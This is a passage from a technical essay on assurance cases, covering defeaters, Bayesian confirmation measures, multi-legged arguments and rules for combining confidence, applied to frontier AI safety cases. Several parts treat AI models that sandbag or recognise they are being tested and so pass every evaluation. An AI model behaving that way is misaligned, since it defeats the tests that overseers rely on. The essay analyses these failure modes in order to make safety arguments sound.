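When the software evaluates the top claim, it treats accepted doubts as refuted. It can therefore label the claim "true" merely because the developers judged some doubts to be small, and a bad estimate of risk would undermine the whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the consequences of some doubts are very hard to estimate, and for now they recommend relying on the best efforts of experts.

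This test is hard to pass for claims about catastrophes. The safety case sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues uses a threshold of a one in ten million chance of catastrophe per year. If there is a 1% chance that a model is sandbagging, the developer can accept that doubt only if the yearly chance of catastrophe from a sandbagging model is below one in 100,000. That figure would be hard to defend for a model whose real abilities are, by assumption, unknown.

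Barrett and colleagues apply the same rule to frontier AI, so a case stays incomplete until its developers have dismissed or accepted every defeater. They suggest choosing carefully which defeaters to investigate first. If one of them invalidates the case, finding it early may reduce how long people are exposed to the risk.

### Safe, or not unsafe

Assurance 2.0 can also represent an eliminative argument. For the electric light, the engineer keeps the top claim "the light is OK" and attaches the exact defeater "the light is faulty". Below the defeater, the engineer lists the possible reasons: a faulty bulb, a faulty switch or faulty wiring. These are connected by "or" because any one of them would make the light faulty. The engineer then tries to refute all three to show that the light is not faulty and is therefore OK.

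Under the rules that Bloomfield and colleagues published, a claim that rests on an "or" is true if the sideclaim and at least one of the alternatives are true, and otherwise it is unsupported. Taken literally, this means that refuting all three faults leaves "the light is faulty" unsupported instead of false, because there could be a fourth fault. To show that it is false, the engineer also has to show that the list of faults is complete. The positive argument needs a complete list too, since its sideclaim says that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all that matter. Changing from one method to the other therefore doesn't make completeness easier to defend.

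Bloomfield and Rushby prefer showing that a system is safe to showing that it is not unsafe. They compare this preference to intuitionistic logic, in which refuting a statement's negation is not enough to prove the statement. A positive argument has to include reasons why the design works, whereas a list of refuted worries may not. They concede that the difference is partly one of emphasis, because almost every safety case includes a list of hazards, and nobody can be certain that the list is complete. The conclusion is then really that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". They recommend using ordinary logic with an informal preference for positive arguments.

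Another, practical reason is that regulators review a finished argument and may not want to read every dispute that led to it. One of Rushby's colleagues, Shankar, calls an assurance argument "a brief, not a debate". Others think reviewers should see the disputes, so Clarissa can show or hide the defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby would judge the search for defeaters as engineers judge a search for hazards, by the record of the method and the care taken. They put less trust in the number of resolved defeaters, which people can inflate.

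The preference for positive arguments is harder to follow with AI models. An aircraft engineer can explain why a backup system will take over when the main one fails, but a developer who argues that a model lacks some ability mostly has a record of failed attempts to bring it out. The developer's argument is largely eliminative, even if the diagram begins with a positive claim.

A more general drawback of Assurance 2.0 is that it gives a case with one open doubt the same status as a case that has only just been started. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) adds probabilities as a way to compare arguments, but logical indefeasibility and the search for defeaters remain the main tests.

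### Whether the standard rewards a lack of imagination

If a case counts as indefeasible when its reviewers can't think of a reason to change their minds, unimaginative reviewers will approve it sooner. A philosophical version of this objection concerns scientific laws. The length of a metal bar changes in proportion to its temperature, unless something rigid encases the bar, or someone is hammering one end flat, and so on. Nobody can finish the list of exceptions, so perhaps no claim of this kind can be deductive.

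Rushby replies that an unfinished list of exceptions poses the same problem as an unfinished list of hazards and has the same remedy. The developer adds a sideclaim that the list is sufficient, and supports it with evidence about how the list was made and how well that method has worked before. Rushby describes the attitude as "this is where we make our stand". The list may still be incomplete, but critics have a specific claim to challenge.

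Other people can think of some of the defeaters that a case's developers miss. Rushby wants several reviewers with different points of view. In the 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby propose that assessors sign a "sentencing statement", in which they explain how they explored doubts and what evidence could disprove the case. The Defeater Cards of Gohar and colleagues and the categories in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* can also help reveal gaps in a search for defeaters.

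These measures turn a private feeling of certainty into a record that others can criticise. The value of that record depends on experience with the method. Rushby notes that no civil aircraft has had a catastrophic failure attributed to software assured to the highest level of DO-178B or its successor, DO-178C. But two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed because of a flight-control system whose software, as far as Rushby knew, met its requirements. The requirements were wrong, and Rushby says that Boeing apparently took no care in applying the separate guidelines for checking them. A good track record for one part of a case is therefore little evidence that the other parts are sound. AI developers have no comparable track record for any part of their cases.

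The standard could also encourage reviewers to raise endless far-fetched doubts. Rushby expects the opposite, because a nearly finished case already answers most objections, and reviewers can quickly dismiss repeated or irrelevant ones. This seems right for a mature technology, but in AI, experts may disagree about whether a doubt such as sandbagging is far-fetched or obvious, and the field has no settled answer.

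### Whether any AI case could pass

Bloomfield and Rushby come close to agreeing that no case for a current AI model could meet their standard. In 2024 they wrote that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding of how the given system works", which nobody has for a large language model. In their 2022 report, they say that it may be infeasible to find reasons to trust a system that uses machine learning once it is built, because such systems lack the kind of design that could provide those reasons. Rushby wrote in 2020 that assurance depends on considering every possible contingency, so people must be able to list them. That is difficult for a chatbot, because a customer can type anything into it.

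One reply is to make the case about a simpler program that constrains the model. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's files, and a short conventional program blocks every attempt to delete anything outside one folder. Engineers can understand that program fully, so a case that the agent will not delete files elsewhere needs little trust in the agent. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach for components that people cannot trust on their own. It works when a simple program can recognise the harmful action. But deciding whether an answer would help an attacker requires understanding language, so the program that checks answers would probably be another AI model with the same problem.

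Rushby suggests collecting some of the evidence while the system is running. This could help in an unpredictable environment, since engineers wouldn't have to foresee every situation. It would help less with a single catastrophic failure, because the evidence might arrive too late.

The method also allows gaps during development if the developers label them. They can mark an incomplete step with a sideclaim that reads "something missing here" and has no evidence beneath it. An AI developer could write a whole case this way to show where the argument lacks support, but the top claim would remain unsupported until the developer filled the gaps or showed that they were small enough to accept. A narrow claim about a weak model might pass, such as the claim that a model which cannot write working code will not write new malware, but for the most capable models the large gaps are in the most important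 claims.

A company might still decide to release such a model, and a case that shows the gaps would at least make clear which doubts the company was accepting. But indefeasibility is less useful as a pass mark when every important case fails. A regulator could not use it to distinguish between two AI developers whose top claims are both unsupported, and would still have to compare the doubts that each had left open.

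## How weak pieces of evidence combine in support of one claim

A regulator comparing two cases that both have open doubts has to judge how much each piece of evidence contributes. Few claims in an assurance case can be observed directly. Engineers can't see that a large program is correct by looking at it, so they test it, review it and analyse its code. Rushby explains that each of these methods gives only a partial, indirect view, so engineers combine them. The strength of the combined evidence depends on how strong each item is and on whether one mistake could undermine several of them.

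### Strong belief without strong evidence

A reader can strongly believe a claim after seeing evidence that did little to strengthen that belief. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, software that has passed its tests has a 99.5% probability of being correct. But they assume that the probability was already 98.5% before testing and that faulty software would pass about a third of the time.

Fairly strong evidence can also leave a claim improbable. Suppose a medical test always detects a disease that 1% of people have, but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. A positive result is ten times as probable for a sick person as for a healthy one, which makes it fairly strong evidence. Yet only about 9% of the people who test positive are ill, because far more people are healthy than sick. When psychologists ask people for this probability, the average answer is 85%. Bloomfield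 and Rushby suggest that people are instead judging how strongly the result indicates the disease.

Confirmation measures describe the strength of the evidence separately from the final belief. Here is an illustrative example. Let C be the claim that an AI model is safe, with a prior probability of 0.5. A safe model always passes a certain test, and a dangerous one passes a third of the time. If E is a pass, then P(E) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ⅓ = ⅔, and Bayes' rule gives P(C | E) = 0.5 / ⅔ = 0.75. Three common measures, with logarithms to base 10, are:

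- Keynes (1921): log [P(C | E) / P(C)] = log (0.75 / 0.5) ≈ 0.18
- Eells (1982): P(C | E) − P(C) = 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25
- Good: log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)] = log (1 / ⅓) = log 3 ≈ 0.48

All three are zero for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. The ratio inside Good's measure is the likelihood ratio, here 3. I. J. Good and Alan Turing used the measure for codebreaking in the Second World War. It is convenient because Bayes' rule has a simple form in terms of odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

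odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

The odds in the example rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a probability of 0.75. For independent items of evidence, the likelihood ratios multiply and Good's measures add.

The measures can differ widely for the same test. A reader whose belief starts at 0.9 instead of 0.5 moves to 0.96 after a pass. Belief had little room to rise, so Keynes's measure is only 0.03 and Eells's is 0.06, while Good's is still 0.48. Good's measure therefore seems the most useful for a regulator who does not share the developer's prior.

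The starting probability can also make strong evidence look weak on Keynes's measure. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an expert who goes from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9). Keynes's measure for this change is 0.26, which they find "rather lukewarm", but the maximum from a starting probability of 0.5 is only log 2, or 0.30. Good's measure for the same change is 0.95, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9.

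Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree when evidence is very strong, and they recommend using several because each requires different judgements from the assessor. Keynes's measure also equals log [P(E | C) / P(E)], so an assessor can estimate it both ways and look for a mistake if the answers differ. Good's measure requires an estimate of how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, which is useful for a developer who would like the claim to be true to consider.

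Evidence that looks favourable can count against a claim. Good imagined that we live in one of two worlds. One has a hundred black ravens and no ravens of any other colour, and the other has a thousand black ravens and one white one. Each also has a million other birds. Someone picks a bird at random and it turns out to be a black raven. This is about ten times as probable in the second world, so it is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black. If the two worlds were equally probable to begin with, the probability of the claim falls from 0.5 to about 0.09.

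### What another test adds

Suppose a reader has already seen one item, E₁, and then sees another, E₂. The probability that C, E₁ and E₂ are all true can be written in two ways:

P(C | E₁, E₂) × P(E₂ | E₁) × P(E₁) = P(E₂ | C, E₁) × P(C | E₁) × P(E₁)

Cancelling P(E₁) and rearranging gives the factor by which the new item raises belief:

P(C | E₁, E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The factor is large if the claim predicts E₂ but someone who knows only E₁ would find E₂ surprising. Another item of the same kind as E₁ is rarely surprising. After one pass, belief that the model is safe is 0.75. A safe model is certain to pass again and an unsafe one passes with probability ⅓, so the probability of a second pass is 0.75 + 0.25 × ⅓ = 0.83. A second pass therefore multiplies belief by 1 / 0.83 = 1.2, raising it to 0.90. A third pass then has a probability of 0.93 and raises belief to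 0.96.

The odds form gives the same answer more quickly. Three independent passes have a combined likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so even prior odds become 27 to 1 and belief is 27/28, or 0.96. This seems like strong support from three tests that each miss a third of dangerous models.

### One reason behind every pass

The calculation treats every test as a fresh chance to catch a dangerous model. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model passes every test for one shared reason. The scoring program might report a pass whatever the model does, for example, or the model might recognise that it is under test. If no such reason exists, the tests work as before. A dangerous model then passes n tests with probability

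0.2 + 0.8 × (⅓)ⁿ

For three tests this is 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.23, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.23, or about 4.4 instead of 27, and belief reaches only 0.81. Ten passes raise the likelihood ratio only to 5 and belief to 0.83. If the developer instead redesigns the tests so that the chance of a shared reason is 2%, three passes give a likelihood ratio of about 18 and a belief of 0.95.

The table gives the likelihood ratio, with belief in brackets. All the figures are illustrative and assume a prior of 0.5.

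| Chance of a shared reason | 1 pass | 3 passes | 10 passes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 (0.75) | 27 (0.96) | 59,049 (0.99998) | No ceiling |
| 20% | 2.1 (0.68) | 4.4 (0.81) | 5.0 (0.83) | 5 (0.83) |
| 2% | 2.9 (0.74) | 18 (0.95) | 50 (0.98) | 50 (0.98) |

To find the ceiling, let s be the chance of a shared reason in a dangerous model, and r the probability that a dangerous model passes one test without it. The likelihood ratio after n passes is

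1 / [s + (1 − s) × rⁿ]

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the likelihood ratio approaches 1/s. With a prior p, belief can never exceed

p / [p + (1 − p) × s]

which is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 when p is 0.5 and s is 0.2. A regulator who starts at 0.5 and wants to reach 0.95 needs a likelihood ratio of 19. No number of passes will provide it unless s is below 1/19, or about 5%.

The expression in brackets adds the chance that a dangerous model passes for a shared reason, s, to the chance that it passes by luck, (1 − s) × rⁿ. More tests reduce only the luck term. After one test in the 20% case, luck accounts for 0.27 and the shared reason for 0.20. A second test raises belief from 0.68 to 0.78, while halving s would raise it only to 0.71. After three tests, luck accounts for only 0.03. A fourth test raises belief from 0.81 to 0.83, while halving s would raise it to 0.88.

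So it makes sense to run more tests while luck accounts for most of the remaining doubt, and to work on the shared defeater once that accounts for most of it, though the cost of each also matters. If the developer cuts the chance of a shared defeater to 2%, luck is again the larger source of doubt after three tests, and a fourth test raises belief from 0.95 to 0.97. In Rushby's terms, luck is a graduated defeater and the shared defeater is a noetic one.

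The passes also make the shared reason more probable. The probability that the model is dangerous and will pass everything for the shared reason starts at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. After ten passes, it is 0.17 and accounts for practically all of the remaining doubt. The same effect doubled the probability of the unlisted explanations in the earlier hacking example.

A check aimed at the shared reason can therefore be useful even if it looks almost uninformative on its own. Suppose investigators use a method that finds the shared reason nine times in ten when it exists and never raises a false alarm, and they find nothing. They would also find nothing for 82% of dangerous models, since most dangerous models in the example have no shared reason. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, and the result alone would raise belief from 0.5 to 0.55. But after three passes it raises belief from 0.81 to 0.95, because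 by then most of the remaining doubt is about the shared reason.

The software example by Bloomfield and Rushby shows a similar gain. Testers check the software's output against an oracle, which is whatever supplies the correct output. If the oracle is poor, faulty software can pass. When engineers test only after they have high confidence in the "testability" of the specification from which the oracle comes, the probability that faulty software passes falls from 33% to 13%. The likelihood ratio of a pass rises from about 3 to 7.5 without any additional tests. Bloomfield and Rushby invented the probabilities, so the example shows only how such a check can help.

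The chance of a shared reason is hard to estimate. If it is 10%, the ceiling on belief is 0.91, and if it is 40%, the ceiling is 0.71. The test results can't be used to choose between these figures, because a safe model and a model with a shared reason produce the same record. The estimate has to come from another kind of investigation, and a reader who distrusts it should place little weight on the final belief, however many tests there were.

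### Arguments with more than one leg

One response is to build two or more arguments for the same claim, each with its own evidence and assumptions. Engineers call these the legs of a multi-legged argument. A British defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, suggested a logical proof for one leg and statistical testing for the other. Sometimes the legs differ only in who did the work, which gives some protection against individual mistakes.

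Supporting a claim with two different arguments resembles running two different programs side by side so that the system fails only if both do. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, explored whether diversity could increase confidence in a claim as it increases a system's reliability. But studies of such systems have found that different programs rarely fail independently, and there is little reason to expect arguments to be more independent. Two arguments that each justify 90% confidence would justify 99% together only if the doubts about them were independent.

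Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out what a second leg adds in a simplified case. The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. In the testing leg, the oracle reports no failures in 4,602 tests. (The earlier example needed 4,603, but a Bayesian calculation that starts with every failure probability equally likely needs one fewer.) In the verification leg, engineers verify that the system meets its specification.

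Each leg depends on an assumption. The test results mean little if the oracle is wrong, and the verification means little if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright make pessimistic assumptions about both problems. A wrong oracle passes every system, and so does verification against a wrong specification. They then calculate the doubt that remains, which is the probability that the claim is false even though everything succeeded. It varies a great deal with what an expert believes beforehand:

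| Expert's prior beliefs | Doubt after verification alone | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| Example B | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |

The second leg removes almost two thirds of the doubt in example A, but adding verification to the tests removes only about a sixth in example B. Treating the legs as independent and multiplying their doubts would have given 0.014 for A and 0.009 for B. Both figures are too optimistic, the one for B by a factor of seven.

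The two examples differ in several ways, including how well verification works, but much of the difference comes from how the two assumptions are related. Both experts see a 10% chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. Expert B gives each a 20% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of both would be only 4%, so this expert evidently thinks they tend to occur together. Expert A gives the specification a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle a 50% chance. Independence would then imply 17.5%, so this expert thinks each mistake is less likely if the other has occurred.

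That belief is odd if testers derive the oracle from the specification. Littlewood and Wright expect doubts about the two to be positively correlated. If expert A's doubts were independent and everything else stayed the same, the model would give a doubt of about 0.07 after both legs, not 0.045. The large benefit in example A is therefore possible but probably not typical.

In example B, the doubt after both legs stays above 0.06 however many clean tests there are, because the record may contain nothing that reveals a wrong oracle and a wrong specification. Confidence is limited in the same way in the example with a shared reason.

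### When good news lowers confidence

A successful second leg can slightly reduce confidence. Suppose the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, as in example B, but are always wrong together. In the model, doubt then rises from about 0.09 after testing alone to about 0.10 after both legs.

This happens because verification always succeeds against a wrong specification, whereas even a perfect system fails verification against a correct one one time in ten. A successful verification therefore makes it slightly more likely that the specification is wrong. In this example, a wrong specification also means a wrong oracle, so the test results lose some of their value too. Littlewood and Wright think such a close link between the two errors may be implausible. The effect also depends on their pessimistic assumption that every system passes verification against a wrong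 specification.

Confidence can fall much further in an argument with only one leg. Littlewood and Wright searched by computer for strange cases and found one in which an expert starts with 99.6% confidence in the claim. After the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure, the expert's confidence drops to 66.8%.

The expert's other beliefs explain this apparently absurd result. The expert is almost sure that the system has some faults and thinks it probably fails about four times in 10,000 demands. That rate would satisfy the claim, but the tests should then have produced about seven failures. When none appears, the expert begins to suspect the oracle, and the probability that it is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. The expert also believes that a wrong oracle usually comes with a wrong specification, so the probability of a wrong specification rises from 0.4% to 33%. A system built to a wrong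 specification would probably fail far more often than the claim allows.

A very clean test record can therefore be a reason to doubt the tests. Real experts may never hold this combination of beliefs, and Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such cases arise in practice. But when a developer reports a much cleaner record than people expected, it still seems right to check whether the tests could have detected a failure before treating the record as good news.

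Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for one claim might give more confidence in an AI safety case, but they leave the question open. The results for conventional systems suggest that this depends less on the number of arguments than on the assumptions they share. For example, if two teams test a model with the same scoring program, a fault in that program would invalidate both sets of results.

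### Tests of software that may have no faults

Conventional safety engineering has a good way to combine two very different kinds of evidence: a record of operation without failures, and everything that already made engineers think the software has no faults.

A record of operation without failure cannot by itself support the most demanding claims. Critical failures of an airliner's systems must be so rare that nobody expects one during the life of all aircraft of the same type, which means no more than about one in a billion hours. If a system has run for n hours without a failure and engineers know nothing else about it, they can predict at best a roughly even chance of another n hours without one. To support the required figure, they would need a billion hours without a failure, or about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby note that testing a thousand copies at once would still take more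 than a century.

But engineers normally also know how the developers wrote the software, and they may have proofs, reviews and analyses of the code. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use such evidence to support a prior probability p that the software has no faults that could cause the failures of concern. Software without these faults never fails in this way, however long it runs. If it does have faults, let q be its probability of failure on each demand. After t demands without a failure, the probability of surviving another u demands is

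R = [p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ᵗ⁺ᵘ] / [p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ᵗ]

The denominator is the probability of handling the first t demands without failure, and the numerator is the same probability for all t + u demands.

Nobody knows q, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that makes R as low as possible. If q were close to 1, the first few clean demands would have shown that the software has no faults. If q were close to zero, faults would hardly matter. The worst value is in between, where faulty software has a fair chance of surviving the first t demands by luck and then failing later. They prove that spreading the probability over several values of q cannot make R any lower. This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference.

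Here is the worst-case probability of no failure for two priors:

| Prior probability of no faults | Over as many demands again | Over ten times as many | However long it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

For example, suppose engineers think a car's safety system is equally likely to have faults or be free of them. If a fleet of these cars then runs for a year without a failure, the chance of another such year is at least 83%. Without this prior belief, the predicted chance would have been about 50%.

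The benefit for aircraft is larger because the engineers start with more confidence and, before the first passenger flight, need assurance only for the first few months and the first few aircraft. As the aircraft accumulate operating hours without failure, the engineers repeat the calculation, using the longer record to predict further ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that about 10,000 hours of initial testing might then be enough, instead of a billion.

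The worst-case calculation gives a much lower chance of survival than assuming that every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely, as someone who has no idea what q is might do. With a prior of 0.5 and 100 clean demands, the chance of surviving another 100 is 83% in the worst case and 99.5% if all values are equally likely. The the second figure is so high because the equal-likelihood assumption, which seems very pessimistic, implies that faulty software fails on half of its demands on average. Software that bad would fail almost at once, so a short clean record appears to rule out faults. Strigini and Povyakalo also warn that their worst case applies only to predicting future survival. Engineers cannot use it to calculate, say, a cautious probability that the software has no faults, because a different prior would be the worst one for that purpose.

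The last column of the table shows how much the prediction depends on the prior. Over a long enough life, R falls to p, so a prediction of 0.93 over ten times the observed period comes mostly from the engineers' assumed prior of 0.9. The test record shows that any faults are unlikely to cause frequent failures, but it is much weaker evidence that there are no faults. Rushby points out that even with a prior of 0.9, an authority that approves ten types of aircraft should expect one of them to have faults.

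A single real failure removes the whole benefit. It proves that the software has faults, so p becomes zero, and a cautious engineer who knows little about q must assume that q is high. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength of the method, because people normally take a supposedly faultless product out of service when it fails, and either correct it or show that the fault is tolerable. If they correct it, the new version needs a new prior.

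Engineers can support that prior by pointing to similar products from the same organisation that turned out to have no faults, or by showing that their verification methods catch nearly all faults. The record of past products is never conclusive, because a product that has run for years without trouble may still contain a fault that no one has triggered. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore allow a very small probability of failure instead of zero. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, uses the operating experience of earlier, similar systems to support this kind of claim. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) apply conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars, which would otherwise need an infeasible number of test miles, but the method helps only if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety before the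 cars reach the road. Such reasons are much harder to identify for a neural network.

The formula also assumes that each demand gives an independent chance to fail. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) removes this assumption by including doubts about it in the calculation, and derives cautious limits on the probability of failure for systems that have passed all their tests.

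## How confidence passes up through an argument, and whether the numbers can be trusted

To judge a whole assurance case, a decision-maker has to combine the strength of the evidence for each claim. The usual method is to give every item at the bottom of the argument a probability and then work upwards one step at a time. The result depends at least as much on the rule for combining these probabilities as on their values.

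### Two rules for a claim that needs all its subclaims

Suppose claim C is true whenever subclaims A and B are both true. C is then at least as probable as A and B together, and

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If A and B are independent, P(B | A) is the same as P(B), so the two probabilities simply multiply. With n independent subclaims this gives the product rule:

P(C) ≥ P(S₁) × P(S₂) × … × P(Sₙ)

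The other rule starts from doubt, which is 1 minus confidence. "A and B" can fail only if A is false or B is false, and the chance that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

P(A false or B false) ≤ P(A false) + P(B false)

The doubt about claim C is at most the sum of the doubts about its subclaims. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of this sum-of-doubts rule, but the rule holds without it. If two subclaims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true is 0.81 if they are independent, and at least 0.80 whether or not they are. It could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90, depending on how the two are correlated.

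Bloomfield and Rushby offered both rules in earlier versions of Assurance 2.0, and Barrett and colleagues tried them on part of a cyber-misuse case for an AI model. The claim is that the company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three subclaims:

- Detection: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- Revision: the company updates its safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
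- Removal: the company takes the model offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false.

Each subclaim has some evidence and a sideclaim. For removal, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the sideclaim is that the test was realistic. A seventh component, the sideclaim for the whole step, is that the three activities follow one another without delay. These are the illustrative values for the other six:

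| Subclaim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The three products multiply to 0.22, and including the seventh component brings the confidence in the seven-day claim to about 0.2. Summing the doubts instead gives a confidence of 0, because the six doubts in the table already add up to 1.3, and the rule guarantees nothing when the total is more than 1.

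Nobody meant these values as estimates for a real company. The more useful calculation is how good the components would have to be for the claim to reach 95%. If all seven have the same confidence p, the two rules give

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.9929

Either way, each component needs about 99.3% confidence. For removal, someone would have to be 99.3% sure that the test of the emergency procedure was realistic, even though executives in a real emergency would lose money by following it. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such figures, and this example is a small fragment of one case. If a case had 500 independent components at 99.3% each, the product of those figures would be about 3%. For the product to reach 95%, each component would need about 99.99%.

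### Why a more thorough case scores lower

Under both rules, adding any uncertain component lowers the result. Suppose a developer writes a case with three subclaims at 0.95 each, for a product of 0.86. A more careful colleague notices that the argument also assumes no delays between the stages and adds this as a sideclaim at 0.95, which lowers the product to 0.81. The lower figure is the better estimate, because the argument depended on that assumption all along. But a regulator who compares developers by their scores would prefer a developer who left the assumption out.

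Dividing a claim into smaller steps can have the same effect. If an assessor splits a claim with 0.9 confidence into two steps, each step should be easier to justify. Two steps at 0.95 would multiply to about 0.90, so the total would barely change. But if the assessor gives each step 0.9 out of habit, the total drops to 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby suggested adjusting the result upwards by hand to reward careful argument, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to compare.

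A worse problem arises when a developer adds a subclaim as extra support. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run but might after a fault. The developer then adds static analysis, which examines the code without running it and gives 90% confidence in the same conclusion. The product rule multiplies the two figures as if both subclaims were necessary. The result is 85.5%, so the extra support appears to make the claim less likely.

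In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and the sum of doubts for general use, because they had found that the figure for the top claim was always very low and hardly depended on the argument. In logic, every set of subclaims is a list of things that must all be true, but developers use several subclaims for different reasons. The new method has a different formula for each reason.

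### Four cases in place of one rule

Bloomfield and Rushby now think of subclaims as eliminating concerns, which are possible situations where the parent claim is false. If the subclaims eliminate concerns that make up 90% of the total doubt, confidence in the parent claim is 90%. The calculation therefore depends on how much the subclaims overlap in the concerns they eliminate.

Whatever the formula, the assessor multiplies the result by confidence in the sideclaim and, if necessary, by a factor for the strength of the inference. If confidence is 0.8 in a single subclaim and 0.9 in the sideclaim, and the inference factor is 0.95, then confidence in the parent claim is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684.

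**Diverse subclaims** support the same conclusion in different ways, as testing and static analysis do. A concern survives only if both methods miss it. If they miss things independently, the doubts multiply:

doubt(parent) = doubt(S₁) × doubt(S₂) × … × doubt(Sₙ)

Multiplying doubts of 5% and 10% gives a combined doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. Independence matters most when the individual confidences are low. For two subclaims at 49% confidence each, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence, but the right figure could be anything from 49%, if they eliminate the same concerns, to 98%, if they eliminate entirely different ones.

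The sideclaim is that the two methods are diverse. If confidence in it is 90%, the overall figure is 0.995 × 0.9, or 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to mean that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But 89.5% is below the 95% from testing alone, so adding a second method has lowered confidence again. This happens because multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim assumes that the case provides no confidence if the methods are not diverse. Even if they overlapped completely, the developer would still have the 95% from testing, so a fairer figure would be 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

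The formula can also count a prior belief twice. At the bottom of the argument, confidence is the probability of the claim given the evidence, so it depends partly on what the assessor believed beforehand. Suppose the assessor was already 90% sure that the program had no unreachable code. If static analysis leaves the figure at 90%, it has added nothing, and the combined confidence should be the 95% from testing. But the formula multiplies the two doubts, 10% and 5%, and still gives 99.5%. Likelihood ratios avoid this because they leave the prior out.

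**Partitioned subclaims** each deal with a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard or one component. The assessor gives each part a weight for its share of the total concern, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average:

conf(parent) = w₁ × conf(S₁) + w₂ × conf(S₂) + … + wₙ × conf(Sₙ)

In one example, 60% of the risk comes from hazard 1 alone, 30% from hazard 2 alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards at once. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 0.54 + 0.285 + 0.08 = 90.5%, and multiplying it by the 99% confidence in a sideclaim that the parts are separate and complete gives 89.6%. The subclaims need not be independent, but the parts must not overlap, and confidence in each subclaim must refer only to its own part.

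The weighted average measures how much of the concern the subclaims deal with, not the probability that all three are true, which would be 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 68.4% if they were independent. The average is reasonable if the weights represent where the one real problem is likely to be. If several hazards are certainly present and any one of them could cause a catastrophe, all the subclaims have to be true, so the 90.5% average is too high.

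**Contained subclaims** overlap completely, so that one eliminates every concern the others do. The weaker ones add nothing, and the parent claim gets the highest confidence among them:

conf(parent) ≥ max(conf(S₁), …, conf(Sₙ))

If static analysis found only problems that testing would have found anyway, confidence would stay at 95%. The formula gives a lower bound for any set of subclaims that support the same claim, however much they depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby see little other use for it, but it is a cautious choice when nobody can show that two methods are independent. Treating testing and static analysis as independent would give 99.5% instead of 95%, reducing doubt from 5% to 0.5%.

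**Cumulative subclaims** build on one another in sequence, and the parent claim needs all of them. The formula is the ordinary rule for "and", without any assumption of independence:

conf(parent) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂)

Bloomfield and Rushby put the seven-day claim in this group. Its subclaims are already conditional, since revision starts when the company detects an attack and removal starts when the top claim becomes false. The calculation is therefore 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or 21.8%, the same as under the old product rule. So the new method has not helped in the only case where anyone had applied the old one to frontier AI. A chain of seven necessary steps would still need about 99.3% confidence at each step.

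Even 21.8% understates the probability of the seven-day claim. If detection took two days and revision took three, the detection subclaim would be false, but the company could still have the model offline on the sixth day. The company might avoid some of this pessimism by estimating the total time directly instead of giving each stage its own deadline.

This table, adapted from one by Bloomfield and Rushby, applies the old and new rules to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The cumulative row uses conditional probabilities of 0.89 for the second subclaim and 0.95 for the third. The partitioned row treats each confidence as relative to its own part and weights the parts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

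| Rule | Calculation | Result | Assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 | None |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | Subclaims are independent |
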